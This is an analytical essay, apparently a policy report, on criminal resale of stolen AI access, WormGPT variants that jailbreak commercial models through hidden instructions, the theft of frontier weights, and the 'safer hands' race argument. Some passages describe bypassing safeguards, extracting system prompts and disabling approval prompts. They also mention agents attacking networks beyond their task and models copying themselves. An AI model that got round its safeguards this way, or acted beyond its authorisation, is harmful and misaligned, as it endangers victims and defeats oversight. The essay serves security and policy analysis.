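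The best-documented resale business is a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft sued the group's unidentified members in December 2024, and in February 2025 it named four men, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote tools to get around safeguards; providers, who adapted the tools and sold access; and users. Many of the users wanted sexual images of celebrities.

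Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used stolen keys to make thousands of harmful images, and that some also had tools for reaching other companies' models. But three of the seven users it describes did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. They may simply have wanted cheap access to a good model.

The group was bad at keeping secrets. After Microsoft seized one of the group's websites, members speculated online about who the defendants were, and several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One anonymous email claimed that a single reselling service had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft repeated the figure without confirming it.

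By 2026 there was an established trade in stolen access. Anthropic's September report described brokers who buy keys from thieves and supply them to resellers, who replace each key as it runs out. A thief can sell a stolen key or use it for computing at the owner's expense, and the activity looks like the owner's. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political aims) ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic said thieves had taken these keys from its customers and had not broken into its own systems.

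Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two sellers who were new to criminal marketplaces. One offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and the other advertised access to several models as a way to save money. Both quickly attracted interest.

Buyers in this market can't be sure which model they are getting. According to Anthropic, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

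### WormGPT and its successors

Some sellers claim to have a model of their own. The best-known product is WormGPT, which went on sale on a hacking forum in June 2023 as an uncensored alternative to ChatGPT. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) reports that WormGPT's creator built it on GPT-J, a free model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, or weights. A subscription generally cost €60 to €100 a month, and a private installation cost about €5,000. WormGPT closed on 8 August 2023, the same day the journalist Brian Krebs named the man behind it.

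Other sellers then took over the name. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, got access to two later versions, both chatbots on the messaging app Telegram. He concluded that one, advertised in February 2025, passed its customers' requests to xAI's Grok, with hidden instructions to ignore Grok's safeguards. The other dated from October 2024 and used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Its Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, though many of them may never have paid.

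He got most of his evidence by having the chatbots reveal their hidden instructions and describe themselves. Models often get such details wrong, and a seller could plant a false answer. But the second chatbot's instructions included an order not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model", which would be odd to write for any other model.

Xanthorox, a later product, fits the same pattern. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that it was advertised as a "self-hosted AI". But the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) cites it as an example of a service that runs on jailbroken commercial models.

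These sellers mostly do marketing. They rent or download a model that someone else trained, add instructions that stop it from refusing requests, and charge customers who don't know how to do this themselves or don't want an account in their own name. A seller who depends on Grok can go out of business as soon as xAI finds the account.

### Open-weight models on criminals' own machines

A criminal who downloads an open-weight model and strips its safeguards doesn't have to worry about being banned. The original WormGPT probably worked this way. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-J takes up about 12 gigabytes and fits on one good gaming graphics card. The Mixtral version could have run on the seller's own server or on a hosting company's, and Simonovich did not establish which.

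There is much less public evidence of criminals running language models themselves than of criminals misusing commercial services. That could be because few of them bother, or because developers' reports mostly cover the developers' own services.

The criminals who appear in the reports evidently prefer a commercial model to a free one, at least for some work. They put up with bans or steal keys to use Claude, even though they could download a free model and keep it. Quality and convenience are probably both reasons.

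### What do criminals take care over?

These sellers' main selling point is that they have removed the model's safeguards, so a criminal group is almost by definition less careful about misuse than Anthropic or DeepSeek.

The seller of the Grok version of WormGPT added one safeguard to protect a trade secret. A few days after Simonovich got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, he found a new set meant to stop it from revealing them again.

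Criminals also want reliable results, because a password that a model made up wastes their time. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose system re-tested its AI agents' reports before accepting them. The French-speaking hacktivist had agents check the findings of different models. Checks like these would catch some of a model's mistakes, but they would not show that an agent had also broken into a network nobody asked it to attack.

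In the same accounts, the criminals show very little interest in containment. Anthropic's simulated example of the 2025 extortionist's sessions shows the criminal turning off confirmations, presumably Claude's requests for approval before it acts. The ShinyHunters affiliates often gave their agents a general goal and let the agents work out the details, and the affiliates may not have understood the networks they were in. The Russian-speaking criminal did run agents in containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer. But containers are a common way to install software, and the agents were attacking other people's live systems without supervision.

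Neither Anthropic nor Google described a criminal in these cases testing whether a model might act against its operator, or limiting what it could reach in case it did. Their investigators were looking for crimes and might not have noticed such tests. But giving unsupervised agents access to the internet is close to the opposite of containing them.

Criminals do have one reason to keep a model under control, because attacks on some victims draw too much attention. In May 2021, an attack using ransomware from the group DarkSide shut down Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast. DarkSide then said it would check its partners' targets in future. LockBit, another ransomware group, apologised after a partner attacked a children's hospital in Toronto in December 2022, and gave the hospital a free tool to unlock its files. But both groups acted only after the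 damage was done, and the extortionist who used Claude in 2025 was apparently willing to attack emergency services.

### Could criminals run a frontier model?

The weights of a stolen model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up about 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory, so loading the weights would leave about 128 gigabytes free. That space has to hold the text the model is processing, so its size limits how many people can use the model at once.

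A successful criminal group could afford this. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs about $17,000 a month. A single $75,000 ransom would pay for more than four months. About 170 subscribers paying $100 a month would also cover the cost, and that is just over 2% of the membership of that WormGPT channel. Some criminals also have experience moving large amounts of data, as they would need to do with the weights. ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from one technology provider.

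The obstacle is the cost of stealing the model. If one attempt costs $1 million, the maximum for a criminal group's operation on RAND's scale, and one attempt in 20 succeeds, a stolen model would cost $20 million on average. The Russian-speaking criminal sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data. A group would need eight to 13 payments of that size to cover the cost, counting only payments it couldn't have obtained with a free model.

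The free models are also good. In the autumn of 2026, someone who wanted to break into companies could download GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had delayed releasing because of its hacking skills. Within a year or so, open-weight models would probably match any model a criminal group had stolen.

The calculation would change if developers kept a much better model away from the public. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, so criminals were apparently using weaker ones. But the Russian-speaking criminal's stated goal was to use a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. After years of breaking into hotel booking and financial platforms, the criminal tricked an AI supplier's automated testing system into giving up its keys, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model,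 and all of them failed.

This is the clearest sign so far that criminals want models they can't buy. But the criminal was seeking access, which is enough for most crimes. Stealing weights is worth the extra trouble mainly for someone who expects to lose access or has another use for the weights.

### Selling, ransoming or leaking the weights

A group that obtained frontier weights might make more money by selling them to a state than by running them. Banerjee guesses that they would sell for more than $100 million, though he doubts this figure himself. That would be far more than the ransoms these groups demand. But a buyer would have good reason to suspect a fake, since customers have paid for Claude and received another model. The seller would have to prove that the model was real without handing it over, perhaps by letting the buyer send it questions.

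Cybercriminals have tried to sell stolen secrets before. The Shadow Brokers, the group that published the NSA tools later used in NotPetya, first tried to auction them in August 2016. They received almost no bids and released many of the tools free the following April. Nobody has established who they were. Many researchers suspect they worked for a government, in which case the auction may only have been for show.

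Ransom would suit ShinyHunters and similar groups better, because they already make money by threatening to publish what they steal. They would need no chips, and only the developer would have to pay them. But the developer could never be sure that no other copies remained after it paid. In late 2016, hackers stole unreleased episodes of a Netflix series from Larson Studios, a Hollywood sound studio. The studio paid them about $50,000 in bitcoin, and they published the episodes anyway.

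Some thieves might publish the weights without asking for money. Banerjee suggests that hacktivists who believe in open software could do this, but he thinks it very unlikely. He isn't worried about such low-skilled groups, because states would be worse. That is true if both keep their copies private. But a hacktivist who published the weights would give them to every state and criminal group at once, which a state would have strong reasons to avoid.

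A hacktivist group would not need to be very organised to steal and leak a model. In February 2022 a loose group called Lapsus$, some of whose members were teenagers, stole data from the chip company Nvidia and claimed to have about a terabyte of it. The group demanded that Nvidia publish the code for its graphics drivers and remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining, then began leaking files. If it had stolen a frontier model instead, its own carefulness about safety would have mattered only until it put the weights online.

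## Is the argument for "safer hands" self-serving?

The people who argue that powerful AI is safest in American hands are often American AI companies, or officials who want the United States to win. They word the argument in different ways, but it usually has these steps:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI, whatever any one developer decides.
2. How careful the builder is will affect how badly things can go wrong.
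3. Western developers, or democracies in general, are more careful than their rivals.
4. So Western developers should lead, and should guard their models against theft.

The last step also requires the leader to keep its lead and use some of it to work on safety. Edouard Harris, an American AI security researcher, told The Washington Times (2024) that American leadership was an "illusion" because other countries were routinely stealing the technology. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights, so he may have meant research secrets. But if he was right, racing ahead would mostly give thieves better models.

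### Care and political values

Proponents usually claim both that Western developers do more to prevent accidents and misuse and that democracies would use powerful AI for better ends. These claims need different evidence. A dictatorship could test a model thoroughly and then use it to spy on its citizens. Good intentions also wouldn't guarantee that a democracy kept control of its model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made both claims in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay with a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". He feared that a Chinese victory could lead to lasting totalitarian rule. He also thought that the United States would have time to make superhuman AI safe with a lead of one or two years, but not with a lead of one or two months. This second argument depends only on a close race making everyone rush, so it could hold even if Chinese engineers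 were careful.

The claim that the likely thieves are less careful about safety matters more to what Aschenbrenner wrote about theft. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he thought American safety work would be mostly irrelevant if others stole the weights of a human-level AI. That would be true of a careless thief, but a careful one could use the published parts of that work. Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's claims about how soon such AI would arrive rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

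Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at first argued mostly from political values. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by denying chips to its adversaries. He later told ChinaTalk that America had to stay ahead because authoritarian countries would not use powerful AI well, and because a close contest would create a "racing dynamic".

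Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, is the fullest statement of the argument. Anthropic wrote that Chinese researchers' concern about safety had not led to practices as good as those of American labs. But most of the paper is about repression, military power and computing capacity. In its example of what could go wrong, the Communist Party could have used a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview against American infrastructure if a Chinese lab had built one first. That would be deliberate misuse, which is possible even if the model works perfectly.

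Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's warning that projects tied to the Communist Party would run alignment risks that "US companies are carefully preventing". Amodei added that even if those projects avoided the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, which is a concern about power rather than care.

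Amodei added that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead. He also wrote that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put America's lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. If both men were right, America could get the extra year only by widening its lead or persuading China to slow down too.

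American officials talk much more about power than about who would handle AI more carefully. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The fears Axios attributes to officials and lawmakers concern surveillance, hacking and military decisions. Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The main exception is his unsupported claim, in the June memorandum, that rivals neglect human oversight of military AI.

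### The same argument between Western companies

OpenAI's founders first used the argument against Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The emails came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

By September 2017 the founders were using the argument against one another. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that, like him, they feared DeepMind's chief executive could create an AI dictatorship. They added that the company structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator himself.

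Amodei and several colleagues then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers less focused on safety. The rivals it had in mind in 2021 were mostly American. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", so the less suitable builders are now foreign governments.

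Musk founded xAI in 2023, also promising a safer alternative. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, xAI scored far below Google DeepMind, the company Musk had feared. The founders may all have been sincere, but they can't all have been right about who was most careful. Every new company also added a competitor to the race.

The Pentagon used a version of the argument against Anthropic. MINT Lab (2026) describes a March memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", meaning Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the government's records explaining how that control would work.

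China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, makes the same kind of argument about the United States. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) quotes his warning about AI in the hands of "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives". He pointed to the hacking abilities of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. His worry was reasonable given what those models did in the summer of 2026, even if his ministry would like the same abilities for itself.

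### What the critics say

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it makes dialogue harder and encourages people to treat foreigners as enemies. A real race would add pressure to cut corners on safety, and victory could concentrate power dangerously, whoever won.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to build superintelligence. He thought China's policies focused on spreading useful AI through the economy. This was a good criticism of the first step of the argument in 2025, but it is weaker now that Chinese companies release models within months of the American frontier. Still, a company can try to catch up commercially without its government racing towards superintelligence.

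In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accepted the assumption that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage. They argued that this makes racing self-defeating, because a rival that expects to be dominated may attack first, and a rushed project may lose control of its AI. Each country would therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning a race, if it could trust the other. The hypothetical payoffs below show how one country might rate the outcomes.

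| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

With these numbers, the country should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than 4, so the country would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

If the country also thinks its rival is careless, it will expect a worse outcome whenever the rival races. Suppose its payoff falls from 0 to −2 if the rival races alone and from 2 to 1 if both race. The country would then have to be 75% sure that its rival will hold back before it holds back itself. So believing that the rival is careless makes an agreement harder to accept, but better verification could provide the extra assurance.

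The original Manhattan Project also gives reason to be wary of the argument, because the programme outlasted the fear of a worse builder that had started it. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience.

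More recent critics have focused on Amodei. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses him of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he points out that in one part of his essay Amodei expects AI to escape human control, and in another he expects it to obey the Chinese government. Amodei partly answers this by writing "even if they avoid those risks", but a China that lost control of its AI would not dominate anyone with it.

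Critics also attack him from the other side. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead.

Most of these critics don't dispute that Western developers are more careful, but argue that racing would be a bad response even if they were. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, challenged the claim more directly in TIME in August 2025. He wrote that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of that year than in the previous three years combined, and that regulators had removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. This is good evidence of active regulation, but much of the regulation concerns political content, labelling and fraud.

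The Chinese government's replies to Amodei are less useful. The Korea Times reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, complained of "fearmongering", while the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Neither offered evidence about how Chinese developers test their models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised a better objection in the Korea Times article, asking what cooperation on safety would look like while America restricts China's access to chips.

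### Who gains from the argument?

American AI companies plainly benefit from the argument that AI is safer in their hands. Free Chinese models take customers from them, and Lawfare relays an Axios report, based on one anonymous source, that leading labs or their allies were lobbying for a ban on open-weight models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, says companies have cynically invoked competition with China to resist antitrust enforcement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the theory that the essay was marketing for the sale, but takes Amodei's worries at face value.

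Other proponents have interests of their own. Aschenbrenner runs an AI investment fund of over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. Mike Gallagher, who helped launch the House select committee on China, now runs the defence business of the software company Palantir, according to Tech Policy Press' *Who's afraid of the PRC?* *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by tech figures paid influencers to portray China as a technological threat.

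The claim about care may still be true, even if the people making it have something to sell. Suppose Anthropic would say that Chinese developers are less careful 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it weren't. Hearing Anthropic say so should raise a 50% estimate to only 54%. By contrast, suppose Concordia AI would publish results favouring American models 60% of the time if those models were safer and 10% of the time if they weren't. Its results would raise the same 50% estimate to 86%. These rates are hypothetical, but they show why it is better to look for evidence from people who would have preferred a different answer.

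Proponents have sometimes acted against their own commercial interests. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, including those based outside China, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Profit alone doesn't easily explain that decision, though Anthropic may have benefited from goodwill in Washington. Amodei has also proposed limits on how fast his own company progresses.

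The other side has interests too. Nvidia opposes strict limits on chip sales to China and would earn a great deal if America dropped them. Graylin and colleagues report that the Chinese contacts who told them chip controls make labs cut corners also had requests for Washington, most often to take Chinese companies off sanctions and export-control lists.

### Would proponents accept the same standard?

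Anthropic's *2028* paper does cite evidence that others collected. It states that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. It repeats CAISI's jailbreak results for DeepSeek. It also cites an independent test from April 2026, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer dangerous requests about CBRN weapons than American models.

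The publication figure is dated, since Concordia AI later found a much higher share. The larger problem is that all of this evidence concerns misuse or disclosure, while Amodei's September claim was about alignment risks. The worst publicly known alignment failures are American, and he acknowledged in the same essay that incidents had happened "across the industry", including at Anthropic. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that American companies were carefully preventing them.

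A better comparison would look at how each company trains and contains its models. Amodei has offered a basis for this, since Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access so they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. If the evaluators can publish unfavorable findings, this is the kind of scrutiny needed to support the claim that the likely thieves are less careful. No Chinese company is known to have accepted it.

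Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has treated Chinese researchers' concerns as genuine. Clark (2025) described experiments at Fudan University in which AI models copied themselves when told to, and called the work a reminder that long-term safety was "a serious concern for everyone". But researchers' concern is only weak evidence that companies are careful. Writers in AI Frontiers credited China with real progress but still judged its safety work far less mature than America's.

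If DeepSeek let in the same evaluators and did well, Anthropic would probably still want to deny it chips. In *2028*, Anthropic says its concerns are specifically about powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI. In a separate statement on open-weight models, it wrote that the most important fact about distillation is that an authoritarian state backs it. These positions are reasonable, but they don't depend on how careful Chinese developers are.

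The same goes for officials who want every American company ahead of every Chinese one. Someone who cared only about safety practice would want Anthropic to lead, but might well prefer Z.ai to xAI, given their grades in the index. Almost nobody in Washington argues for putting Z.ai ahead of xAI. The safety claim seems to be mainly an extra reason for a policy its supporters would want anyway.

### If the thief were just as careful

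Even if the likely thieves are no less careful about safety, there are still several reasons to guard weights. The most obvious is that stolen models could add to a rival's military power. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues for protecting models that companies use only internally because China could use stolen ones to strengthen its military. A careful Chinese army would arguably be a greater threat than a careless one, because its weapons would work better.

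Theft would also increase the number of organisations that could have an accident. Suppose every operator of a frontier model has a 5% chance each year of losing control of it in a way that does serious harm. With one operator, the yearly risk is 5%. With two independent operators it is 9.75%, and with four it is 18.5%. A thief could therefore nearly double the risk without being any less careful than the company it robbed. The same reasoning applies to every new American developer and to any American agency that stole a Chinese model.

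A thief that caught up would also take away the extra time the leader has for safety work, and criminals could use a leaked model for attacks. The case for guarding weights therefore depends little on the claim that thieves are careless, though other policies depend on that claim more.

| Policy | If rivals are less careful | If rivals are equally careful |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding weights | Strong support | Still strong support |
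| Limiting chip sales to China | May prevent accidents, but may also leave less computing power for testing | Military and political reasons remain |
| Rejecting safety rules at home to stay ahead | Some support | Only the political case for winning remains |
| Slowing down together, with verification | Worthwhile, but needs stronger checks | Worthwhile and easier to agree on |
| Sharing safety methods and incident warnings | The rival has a lot to learn | Both sides can still learn |

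If the rival is equally careful, the case for rejecting safety rules at home loses the most support. The usual excuse for moving fast is that a careless rival would otherwise get there first. Against an equally careful rival, speed adds risk at home without preventing a worse accident abroad. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* disputes that excuse even for a careless rival. It estimates that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, which gives it a lead of one or two years, and argues that safety rules would not use up that lead.

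Slowing American AI development might also slow China's. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to exploit. This would work best if much of China's progress comes from copying, as American officials allege, since a Chinese company that innovated on its own would catch up.

Sharing safety methods is the exception in the table because it is most useful if the rival really is careless. Anyone who believes that Chinese developers neglect safety has a strong reason to help them improve, as long as the methods don't also make their models more powerful. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts but thinks they will go best when America has a large lead. That could be true of bargaining, where the stronger side gets better terms, but it is a poor reason to delay sharing safety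 information such as how a model escaped.

The American government has begun to act on some of this. IFP, an American think tank, recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways of verifying them. In September 2026 Bessent, who in June had called a Chinese lead the biggest risk, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he kept chip controls out of the proposal.

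Graylin found support in Shanghai for something similar, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. That agreement set signals and rules to keep American and Soviet ships from colliding while they continued to shadow each other, and it didn't require either navy to believe that the other was as careful as itself.
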